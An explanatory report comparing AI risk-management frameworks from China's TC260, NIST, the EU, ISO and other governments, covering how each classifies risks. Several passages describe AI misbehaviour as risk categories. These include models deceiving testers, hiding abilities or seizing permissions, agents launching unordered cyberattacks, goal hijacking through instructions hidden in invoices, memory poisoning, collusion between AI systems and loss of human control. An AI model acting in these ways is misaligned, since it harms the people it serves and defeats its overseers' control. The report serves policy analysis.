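# Government frameworks for managing AI safety risks, and how they compare

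## Which government frameworks are being compared, and what are they for?

An AI risk-management framework sets out how to identify, assess, reduce and monitor the risks of artificial intelligence. Governments and standards bodies have published many. The best-known American one is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). China has a series that began with the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 works on the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. The European Union has a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, and the international standards organisations ISO and IEC have standards that any company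 can buy and apply. Most of these texts are voluntary. They differ more than their titles suggest because their issuers wrote them for different readers and purposes.

### Risk and the risk-management cycle

In most writing on AI safety, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Multiplying the two can give a frequent small harm and a very rare catastrophe the same score, so it helps to consider severity separately as well. ISO 31000 (2018 edition), the general standard for managing risk in any kind of organisation, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes unexpected benefits as well as harms. The documents on AI draw more on its procedure than on its definition.

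That procedure begins with context. An organisation settles what a system is for and whom it affects, and it fixes criteria, meaning how much risk it is prepared to accept. Then come five steps:

1. Identification: list what could go wrong.
2. Analysis: estimate how likely each item is and how bad it would be.
3. Evaluation: compare the estimate with the criteria and decide whether it calls for action.
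4. Treatment: give up the activity, make the harm less likely or less severe, share the risk with someone else (an insurer, say), or knowingly accept it.
5. Monitoring: check that the treatment works and watch for new risks, which sends the organisation back to the first step.

Consultation and record-keeping happen throughout this process. AI developers use "evaluation" to mean testing a model, but ISO treats such testing as part of analysis and uses "evaluation" for the decision that follows.

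In an example with invented figures, a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. Its customers include parents of small children and elderly people taking several drugs. The managers decide to accept clumsy answers but no more than one dangerous answer a month. Their list of risks has the chatbot making up a dose, missing an interaction between two drugs, and leaking what a customer typed about an illness. For the analysis, the chain's pharmacists ask the chatbot 1,000 realistic questions and find one answer that could have put someone in hospital. At 50,000 questions a month, that rate means about 50 such answers. In the evaluation, the managers compare this with their limit of one and find the risk far too high.

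The chain then treats the risk by restricting the chatbot to approved leaflets and routing questions about doses to a pharmacist. The staff test again with 10,000 questions and find no dangerous answers, but this still doesn't meet the chain's own criterion. When a test of *n* cases finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 3 in 10,000 here, or 15 dangerous answers a month, and the staff would need about 150,000 clean answers to reduce that figure to one. The managers can keep testing, restrict the chatbot further, or open it to a few customers and read the logs closely. If the supplier changes the underlying model, they repeat the process.

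NIST divides the same work into four functions, which match ISO's steps only roughly. Map covers establishing the context and identifying risks. Measure covers analysing risks and tracking known ones over time. Manage covers ranking risks, deciding whether the system should go ahead, treating the risks that need it and responding when something goes wrong. ISO's evaluation step therefore falls mostly under Manage, and monitoring is split between Measure and Manage.

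Govern, the fourth function, consists of the policies, roles, training and accountability that the other three depend on. ISO 31000 covers these too, but separately from its five-step cycle. NIST applies Govern to every stage of an organisation's risk management, and the other functions to particular systems at particular stages of their lifecycle. In the pharmacy example, Govern covers who can cancel the launch and whether that person's bonus depends on the launch going ahead.

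NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an anonymous online summary. Even so, arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a guide for software architects, describes the framework as a risk-management process rather than a fixed set of controls. The pharmacy chain therefore has to decide for itself whether one dangerous answer a month is the right limit.

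The EU Code keeps closer to ISO's order. It covers systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests such models, reads commitments 2 to 4 as the assessment of systemic risk and commitments 5 and 6 as the mitigations. OpenAI's own policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, follows the same order, moving from identification to analysis to an "acceptance determination", which corresponds to ISO's evaluation, and then to safety mitigations.

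TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes its core logic as risk classification, technical responses and comprehensive governance. In ISO's terms, this is a long identification step and a long treatment step, with the material for evaluation in an appendix on grading. The more important difference is whose risks the framework covers. The cycle in ISO 31000 and the AI RMF is for a single organisation looking at its own systems. TC260 classifies risks for China as a whole, including foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. Many of its measures are ones that only a state can take, such as regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials in which a regulator tolerates some error).

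Discussions of the most capable models often use the terms "CBRN uplift" and "loss of control". CBRN uplift is the extra ability an AI system gives someone to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, beyond what they could manage with search engines, textbooks and other existing tools. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Unlike misuse, it doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

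### Guidelines, standards, codes and laws

A government text called a "framework" may or may not be legally binding. South Korea's AI statute is a "Framework Act" and binds companies, while the Chinese and American frameworks do not. Sorting the texts into four kinds is more useful than relying on the word "framework".

A guideline is advice from a ministry or agency. Organisations may follow part of it or adapt it, and usually nobody certifies that they comply. A technical standard comes from a recognised standards body, whose members agree on the wording through a formal procedure. Some standards contain requirements precise enough for an outside auditor to check. For example, a company can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers management systems for AI. ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, offers only guidance, so it can't be used for certification.

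A code of practice is a set of commitments that a company chooses to sign, and others can then hold the company to them. A law binds everyone within its scope, and the state can punish those who break it. A law can also refer to a standard, and a regulator can judge a company's conduct by a guideline, so a voluntary text may have more force than the word "voluntary" suggests.

### The documents and their status in late 2026

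TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024. Its stated aim was to promote consensus on AI safety among governments, companies, research institutes and others. Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Its main changes were a more refined risk classification and new principles for grading risk, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Framework 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) covered the event in English.

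One of the CAC's own technical centres helped draft version 3.0, according to the official notice carried by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, sees the yearly update as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy. In an interview on Chinese state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says the text is not mandatory, but that regulators can measure companies against it (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

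The American documents are still changing. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise the AI RMF and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. For more than a year the only public sign of this work was a notice that a revision was under way. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. Version 1.0 stays current until a final text replaces it. The diagram published with the draft still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

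NIST's draft seems to use "SI" because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers all federal departments and agencies, though *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some of them still write "AI". NIST presents the draft as the successor to the AI RMF, which suggests that its scope has not narrowed to superhuman machines.

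Two companion documents matter for the most capable models. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1, July 2024) applies the AI RMF to models that produce text, images and similar content, and groups their risks into twelve categories. NIST AI 800-1 gives guidance on managing the misuse of what NIST calls dual-use foundation models, which are large general models that could also be used to cause serious harm. NIST issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. AI 800-1 was still a draft at the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether NIST has finalised it since. NIST has continued to work on the subject, and released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on 24 November.

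In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models (the most advanced ones). This report leaves it out of the comparison because, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had not released it publicly as of September.

Independent experts drafted the EU Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. The comparison covers the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which is meant only for the handful of companies that provide models with systemic risk. NIST's framework has a far wider audience, since organisations of any size in any sector can use it.

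Frameworks elsewhere vary more in form. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes Model AI Governance Frameworks, including one on generative AI and a newer one on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Japan has AI Guidelines for Business. Japan and South Korea also both have national AI statutes, according to the online *AI Governance Handbook*. The Korean statute puts specific duties on companies, while the Japanese one mainly promotes the technology. The British white paper of 2023 is written more for existing regulators than for companies, and sets out five common principles for those regulators to apply in their own fields.

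Australia's National AI Centre issued its Guidance for AI Adoption in 2025, and India's IT ministry its AI Governance Guidelines a few weeks later. Canada tried to legislate. Its bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in Parliament, which leaves a voluntary code that companies sign. (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, despite its name, is a different sort of document: an agenda for scientists, with no rules for companies.)

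The table lists each text's issuer, date and legal force. The dates in the last seven rows are for the editions compared here, which their issuers may have amended since.

| Document | Issuer | Version and date | Addressed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, guided by the CAC (China) | 3.0, September 2026 | Developers, service providers, users; also public authorities | Guidance |
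| AI RMF | NIST (US) | 1.0, January 2023; draft 2.0, December 2026 | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Voluntary |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | NIST | July 2024 | Organisations that build or use generative models | Voluntary |
| Misuse guidance (AI 800-1) | NIST | Second draft, January 2025 | Chiefly developers of dual-use foundation models | Voluntary, draft |
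| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | European Commission, from an expert draft | July 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | December 2023 | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Voluntary; auditors can certify it |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC | February 2023 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Voluntary guidance |
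| Model AI Governance Frameworks | Infocomm Media Development Authority (Singapore) | Generative AI, May 2024; agents, January 2026 | Developers and deployers | Voluntary |
| AI Guidelines for Business | Economy and communications ministries (Japan) | 1.1, March 2025 | Developers, providers, business users | Voluntary |
| AI Basic Act (the "Framework Act") | National Assembly (South Korea) | In force January 2026 | Companies that develop AI or offer it in products and services | Law |
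| A Pro-innovation Approach to AI Regulation | Government (UK) | March 2023 | Existing regulators | Policy paper, no statutory force |
| Guidance for AI Adoption | National AI Centre (Australia) | October 2025 | Organisations that build or use AI | Voluntary |
| AI Governance Guidelines | IT ministry (India) | November 2025 | Industry and government bodies | Voluntary |
| Voluntary code of conduct on advanced generative AI | Industry ministry (Canada) | September 2023 | Companies that develop or run generative systems | Voluntary, by signature |

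The "Western standards" that people often contrast with the Chinese Framework are not all Western. NIST and the EU fit the label well enough, although NIST offers a method to anyone who wants it and the EU asks a few large developers for commitments backed by a law. ISO and IEC do not fit it, because China has a vote in their joint subcommittee on AI, which wrote both 42001 and 23894 and held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. China's member of ISO is the Standardization Administration of China, the same body to which TC260 belongs.

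Borrowing across these lines is common. NIST adapted its description of an AI system partly from an ISO/IEC standard and has promised to align its framework with international standards. TC260 lists cross-border coordination of technical standards among the principles of Framework 3.0.

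## How does China's framework classify AI risks?

TC260's Framework 3.0 sorts AI risks by source into three classes, each based on a description of AI. AI is a product of information technology, so its models, algorithms, data and computing facilities have technical flaws, which create "inherent" risks. It is also a tool that people can misuse through carelessness or malice, which creates "application" risks. Because AI imitates and extends human intelligence, it can also disturb social structures, the natural environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control. These are "derivative" risks, although one heading in the official English version uses "secondary" instead.

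The Chinese word *anquan*, which the title translates as "safety", means both safety and security. English-speaking specialists tend to separate the two, using "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. The double meaning helps explain why made-up answers, hackers and trade sanctions all appear on one list.

The framework's chapter on technical measures groups remedies under the same three headings. In the Chinese text, application risks take up about six pages, inherent risks about three and derivative risks about two. The technical measures against derivative risks fill only about one page, though preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five general principles.

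### Inherent risks

This class has 17 entries in four groups: four on models, three on algorithms, seven on data, and three on computing facilities and the software environment around them. Many would be familiar to engineers in any country. The algorithm entries, for instance, are opaque reasoning, bias, and poor robustness, meaning that a system performs worse when conditions change or someone interferes with it. The first model entry is "hallucination", a model's tendency to make things up. TC260 attributes it to the method itself, because a model uses limited data to approximate a complex world and statistical judgements can't be completely reliable.

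One of the data entries covers synthetic data, which is generated by a computer program instead of collected from observation. Suppose a hospital group trains a diagnostic model on artificial patient records, and the program that generates them produces very few patients with rare diseases. If the group then uses those records to train a second program, which generates the next batch, that batch will contain even fewer of these patients and repeat mistakes from the first. TC260 lists this loss of unusual cases in the entry, along with the build-up of errors and biases. It also warns that someone might work out the real records from the synthetic ones.

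In the entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, TC260 criticises both closed and open models. The company behind a closed model designs the safeguards alone, so outsiders struggle to audit them and users can't adjust them. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can weaken or remove its safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. The criticism of closed models fits with how Chinese companies promote their open-weight ones. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), part of their case is that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify the models.

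The last model entry covers behaviour that departs from the developer's expectations, such as taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers or hiding abilities. TC260 thus treats deception by a model as a technical flaw, in the same group as hallucination.

The framework lists contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails among the inherent risks, but listing a flaw doesn't mean that anyone checks for it. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC technical centre that helped to draft version 3.0, told the state television news service 央视新闻 that regular professional testing for all three was urgently needed.

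### Agents, robots and cyberattacks

TC260 lists agent risks first among the application risks and divides them into four types. One is the risk of identity and permissions, which covers stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive authority. For example, a building firm might let an agent pay its suppliers and, to save time, give it the finance director's login. The agent could then approve payments as well as prepare them, and so could anyone who stole the login.

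An agent's reasoning and planning can fail even when its permissions are right. If the firm tells the agent to clear the backlog by Friday, the agent might misread what the firm wants and pay invoices that match no order. An outsider could cause a similar failure by hiding an instruction in an invoice. TC260 includes such "goal hijacking" under reasoning and planning failures.

Risks from tool calls are a separate type. The agent gets its exchange rates from an outside service, and if someone tampers with that service, the agent calculates correctly but uses false rates. This type also covers malicious and overloaded tools.

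The remaining type of risk involves the agent's memory. Some weeks earlier, a fraudster's email led the agent to record a new bank account for the timber supplier. When the invoice falls due, the money goes to the fraudster, even though nobody is attacking the firm that day. An agent's memory may also keep information it should have deleted, distort what it stores, or leak it to a thief.

The types overlap with the inherent risks. TC260's entry on data poisoning includes tampering with an agent's memory, and the entry on software components includes the plug-ins that agents call. The fraudster's email therefore belongs in two classes. The overlap does little harm if a company uses the list to check that it has overlooked nothing, but counting entries would be a poor way to measure the company's risk.

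All four types concern one agent at a time. Failures that spread through a group appear under the next heading, embodied AI, which means AI with a physical body, such as a robot or a self-driving vehicle. That heading also has four entries:

- Perception: glare, an obstruction or a fake signal misleads the sensors.
- Physical action: a hallucination, a faulty control algorithm or broken hardware injures someone in a factory, an operating theatre or a car.
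- Contact with people: a care or companion robot crosses someone's bodily boundaries, or a user becomes emotionally dependent on it.
- Group coordination: one faulty machine in a warehouse or a drone swarm sets off a chain of failures in the others.

The third heading, on the effect of AI on cybersecurity, covers attackers, defenders and agents that attack on their own. Attackers need less skill because they can instruct a model in ordinary language. Defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of past attacks may stop working altogether, and countries or organisations with weaker AI fall behind. TC260 also describes an agent that has a legitimate task but oversteps its rules and begins an attack that no person ordered. It says that in a severe case this could cause a large-scale incident without warning.

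The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News (央视新闻) that agents and embodied AI now have their own headings because people used to carry their real-world conduct into cyberspace, whereas agents' actions in cyberspace now spill over into the physical world. This explanation fits robots well, but the agent entries are mostly about credentials, tools and stored data, which cybersecurity specialists already know from other software. Agents add the risk that a misled program can go on to act without waiting for a person.

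### Derivative risks

The derivative class covers consequences that can arise without any single product causing them. If thousands of companies each replace a few clerks with software, a town can lose much of its employment even if every system works as intended. Testing the systems individually would not reveal the problem. TC260 introduced the class in Framework 2.0. Its entries included effects on jobs, demand for electricity and other resources, and addiction to humanlike chatbots.

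The framework splits the risk of AI escaping human control across all three of its classes. TC260 lists the possible outcome, AI that people no longer control, as a derivative risk. It lists behaviour that might lead to that outcome, such as deceiving testers, as an inherent risk, and cyberattacks that agents launch without being told to as an application risk.

This arrangement lets a company test now whether its model deceives evaluators, without first settling whether AI will one day permanently escape human control. But it also puts the early signs of such an escape and the possible outcome pages apart, under different headings and with different remedies.

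### Unlawful content and export controls

Two of the inherent risks can lead a model to output "unlawful information". An attacker can use malicious instructions to get the model past its guardrails, or false or biased training data can shape what it produces. Western developers worry about both problems, but "unlawful information" is a broader category in China. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, as well as obscenity and the promotion of terrorism. A chatbot that a user coaxes into arguing for Taiwan's independence therefore has a safety defect, just like one coaxed into explaining how to commit fraud.

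In Framework 1.0, TC260 made the political side explicit by naming "ideological security" among the things AI-generated content could threaten. The word "unlawful" is vaguer, and the scope of the risk changes whenever the law does, without any change to the framework.

The supply-chain entry would be just as unexpected in a Western list. An ordinary risk register might include the risk that deliveries of foreign chips will stop, but TC260 also assigns blame. It writes that "certain countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and "maliciously" cut off the global AI supply chain, which threatens access to chips, software, tools and services. It names no country, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

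The entry dates from Framework 1.0, so it isn't a response to any recent dispute. It covers only controls that other countries impose. By the end of October 2026, China had new AI export controls of its own, which Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, analysed in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

### How the classification changed from 2024 to 2026

Framework 1.0 divided AI risks into two classes. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, described them at the time as risks inherent to AI and risks from its misuse or abuse. TC260 divided the second class, application risks, into cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. "Cognition" meant AI's influence on what people believe, including recommendation systems that narrow what they read and organised "cognitive warfare".

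That first version already included the most extreme risks, but only briefly. One entry covered weapons of mass destruction, and the last entry under ethics raised the possibility that AI would try to seize control from humans. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* nonetheless reported the document under a heading about its "frontier risks".

TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme China announced in 2023. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, describes version 2.0 as the joint work of the government, professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. China Daily quoted the news release, in which an official from CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team, said that the new version balanced innovation with governance and supported cooperation across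 borders.

Version 2.0 added the derivative class and covered severe risks at greater length. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in it about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. They also highlighted its treatment of labour and of knowledge about weapons. Version 1.0 also covered open models, but mainly because developers who reuse a model inherit its flaws. Fixing such flaws would not stop someone from downloading a sound model and deliberately using it for crime.

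Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change from 1.0 to 2.0 a "major leap". In a commentary reported by China Daily (2025), he argued that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The text partly supports this, since concern about human control had been the last entry under ethics and became part of a general principle. But his commentary appeared on the website of the CAC, which oversees the framework.

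ChinaTalk's May 2026 interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, offers a more cautious reading. The specialist says that before Anthropic, an American developer, announced its Mythos model, the Chinese government was considering AI safety but had not made up its mind, and cites Framework 2.0 as one sign of that interest. The two readings are compatible, because a committee can move a risk up its list well before the country's leaders decide how much they would give up to avoid it.

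| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Main additions | First version | Effects on jobs and society; fuller treatment of open models and weapons knowledge | Separate headings for agents, embodied AI and the effect on cybersecurity |
| Open models | Developers who reuse a model inherit its flaws | Greater concern about deliberate abuse | Users can remove safeguards; closed models criticised too |
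| Escape from human control | Last entry under ethics, in the application class | Derivative class, and part of a new general principle | Derivative class; related behaviour also in the other two |
| Known contributors | TC260 | Government, professional and research institutions, companies | TC260, two bodies linked to the CAC, other institutes and companies |

The official notice on 新华网 names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a research institute under the CAC, as a contributor to version 3.0, along with the CAC technical centre where Wang Zhiwei works. The regulator's own staff therefore contributed directly to the text. The notice also mentions companies but doesn't name them, so the influence of particular developers is harder to trace.

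The attention to agents had been building for months. TC260's 2026 work plan made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The newsletter also describes a report on agents from earlier in the year that dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. That report proposed eight new standards, including one on the security of several agents working together. The agent heading in Framework 3.0 has the same practical emphasis, and an appendix of about nine pages adds a separate risk-management framework for agents.

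In his interview with 央视新闻, Wen explained the timing by saying that in late 2025 large models began to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The preface to version 3.0 describes the same change and cites work assistants and phones with built-in agents as products that have reached ordinary users.

In that preface, TC260 also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then do the same. It asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control. According to an English summary attached to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), the framework warns that AI "may show" a self-accelerating trend, but in the stronger Chinese wording, AI has already begun to show one.

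## How do the American, European and other frameworks classify AI risks?

TC260 sorts AI risks by where they come from. NIST sorts them by who is harmed and which desirable quality a system lacks. The EU AI Act sorts them by what people use a system for. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code, which covers only the most advanced models, starts from what a model can do.

The frameworks can therefore classify the same incident quite differently. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to an app, which returns a fake nude picture of her. TC260 would class this as an application risk, because it is misuse of a tool. NIST would count it as harm to a person and, in its list for generative AI, as abusive content. The EU AI Act's ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes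 into force* (2026). Developers who signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter have to consider whether these images pose a systemic risk, but could well conclude that they don't, because much weaker models can produce them too.

### NIST's harms and qualities

In version 1.0 of the AI RMF, NIST groups harms by who or what suffers them. Harm to people includes injury to one person's rights, safety or livelihood, discrimination against a community, and damage to society, for example to democratic participation. Harm to organisations means disrupted operations, security breaches, lost money or a damaged reputation. Harm to ecosystems includes damage to the financial system and supply chains as well as the natural environment.

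These groups help an organisation notice victims it might otherwise overlook, such as people who never use its product. They don't help it find the fault. For that, NIST has a second list, of seven characteristics that a trustworthy system should have:

- Validity and reliability: the system does its intended job and keeps doing it.
- Safety: it doesn't endanger people, property or the environment.
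- Security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures.
- Accountability and transparency: people can find out about the system and who answers for it.
- Explainability and interpretability: people can understand how it works and what its results mean.
- Privacy: it protects personal information.
- Fairness: its makers look for harmful bias and keep it in check.

NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. A hospital with few records of a rare disease might make the data less precise to protect its patients' identities, but the resulting system might then diagnose those patients less accurately. NIST leaves the choice between privacy and accuracy to the hospital.

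Catastrophic misuse fits this list poorly. A model that gives someone correct instructions for making a nerve agent is valid and reliable, and may also be transparent and fair. It fails on safety, but a delivery robot that bumps into pedestrians also fails on safety. An organisation can classify both cases correctly without learning that they call for very different responses.

The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 is more specific. The online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* gives the names of its twelve risks, to which short explanations are added here:

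1. CBRN information: easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Confabulation: NIST's term for hallucination.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement to self-harm.
4. Data privacy: leaks of personal data, or correct guesses about someone's private life.
5. Environmental impacts, chiefly from the computing power that models need.
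6. Harmful bias, including worse performance for some groups or languages.
7. Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally attached to it.
8. Information integrity: cheap, large-scale misinformation and disinformation.
9. Information security: help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself.
10. Intellectual property: copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets.
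11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children and of adults who haven't consented.
12. Value chain and component integration: faults that come in with other companies' data, models or software.

NIST lists the risks alphabetically by its own names for them, so weapons come first, but the order doesn't reflect importance. The list mixes model behaviors, such as confabulation, with value chain problems, which concern how companies buy and assemble software. Loss of control has no entry of its own. The closest risk is overreliance, which falls under human-AI configuration, but it differs because a person who trusts a chatbot too much can still switch it off.

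Politics may change these lists. In 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF, which most directly affects the framework's treatment of fairness and environmental harm. The instruction did not cover the profile. If NIST applied it there too, it would have to rework at least the entries on information integrity and harmful bias, and perhaps the one on environmental impacts.

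### The EU AI Act: sorting by use

*Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) lists the EU AI Act's four risk tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. A system's tier depends mainly on its purpose. The high-risk tier includes eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and democratic processes. It also covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

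In June 2026 the European Parliament announced the approval of a package that simplified the law and added the ban on "nudifier" apps (*AI Act* press release, 2026). The package kept the tiers but delayed some duties. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that providers in the eight areas have 16 more months to comply, but their duties on risk management, data and human oversight are unchanged.

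| Tier | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; intimate images of people without their consent | Ban | February 2025; 2 December 2026 for intimate images |
| High | Screening job applicants; assessing asylum claims; AI safety components in lifts | Risk management, data governance, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 for the eight areas; August 2028 for regulated products |
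| Limited | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters; most video games | No new duties | Not applicable |

A company's duties depend on which tier its AI system falls into, and that can be hard to work out. Al-Maamari cites a 2023 study of more than 100 AI systems by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, which placed 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low-risk tier, and couldn't tell whether the other 40% were high-risk. Legislators hadn't yet settled the final wording, so the unclear share may be smaller now. But some of the difficulty comes from classifying systems by use, since one product can have several uses and customers invent new ones.

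Classifying AI systems by use can give the opposite result from classifying them by capability. A recruitment firm might rank applicants with a small machine-learning model that it trained on a laptop, using its records of past hires. The model has no dangerous abilities, but it can keep people from getting jobs, and the EU AI Act treats ranking applicants as high-risk. A powerful language model that filters spam falls in the minimal-risk tier, even if the same model could help someone break into a power grid. Classifying by declared use would miss that threat, because an attacker would not declare the purpose or apply for a conformity assessment.

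The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that carry systemic risk. This is because a capability exists before anyone chooses a use for it, and often only the developer can limit it. The Act is therefore only partly "use-based", although many summaries describe it that way. A company that builds a recruitment product on its own model can have duties under both the rules for models and the rules for uses.

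### The EU Code: four fixed risks and a search for others

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) sets out the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of companies that build on a model.

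Signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must always assess four such risks: CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, either by letting less skilled people carry them out or by making skilled attackers more effective. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, publishes the text on its website *AI Act Documents*.

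A developer can't drop any of these four from its assessment by arguing that its model is harmless. It may still conclude, after the assessment, that the risk is acceptable. For everything else, it follows a procedure:

1. Compile a list of risks that the model might create and that might be systemic. The Code has five broad types to work from: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples range from major accidents and privacy to concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The developer also takes into account research, past incidents and near misses, experience with similar models, and warnings from the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models.
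2. Analyse the nature of each candidate. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the legal definition: a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant effect on the EU market, and the ability to spread at scale. Six others strengthen the case. The risk may grow with capability or with the number of users, strike quickly, set off further risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few people cause disproportionate harm.
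3. Analyse where each candidate might come from. The Code lists 14 capabilities (such as long-range planning), 10 propensities, or tendencies (such as colluding with other AI systems), and 13 features of a model's design or surroundings (such as access to tools and weak human oversight).
4. Decide which candidates are systemic risks, and add the four fixed ones.
5. Write scenarios that describe how each risk on the final list might materialise.

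A hypothetical company has built a model that can manage a firm's bank accounts for weeks without supervision. Its staff start by listing two possible risks. Users might become emotionally dependent on the model, which would affect public mental health, or thousands of copies might react to the same rumour and empty a bank within an hour.

The bank run meets the essential conditions fairly easily. Earlier models were too unreliable to manage accounts, firms across Europe would use this one, and one bank's failure could spread to others. The run would also happen fast. The staff look for sources of the risk and find access to payment systems, a large number of business users and poor coordination between copies of the model. They write a scenario in which a false news report appears on a Friday afternoon, which lets them test how the model reacts.

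Emotional dependence is harder to classify. It could affect millions of people, but users have become attached to far simpler chatbots, so the staff might decide that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. A critic could reply that the new model is much more persuasive and that the additional dependence is specific to it. The Code doesn't settle this, but signatories commit to interpreting the lists in good faith in doubtful cases, taking probability and severity into account.

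The legal definition thus leaves out some serious harms because ordinary models can cause them too. This makes sense for rules meant for very few companies (the chairs who led the drafting assumed between 5 and 15), since other laws may cover those harms. A harm's absence from a developer's final list therefore doesn't show that the harm is small. Developers must also include open-ended testing in their evaluations, which helps guard against a poor first list because it may uncover behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

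Developers' own policies also judge these risks differently. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the Code's rules with the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published that year. All five addressed chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks in some form, although Anthropic still described cyber operations as an emerging category. OpenAI tracked AI self-improvement but left nuclear and radiological risks for further research. The most urgent catastrophic outcomes in Meta's policy involved cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

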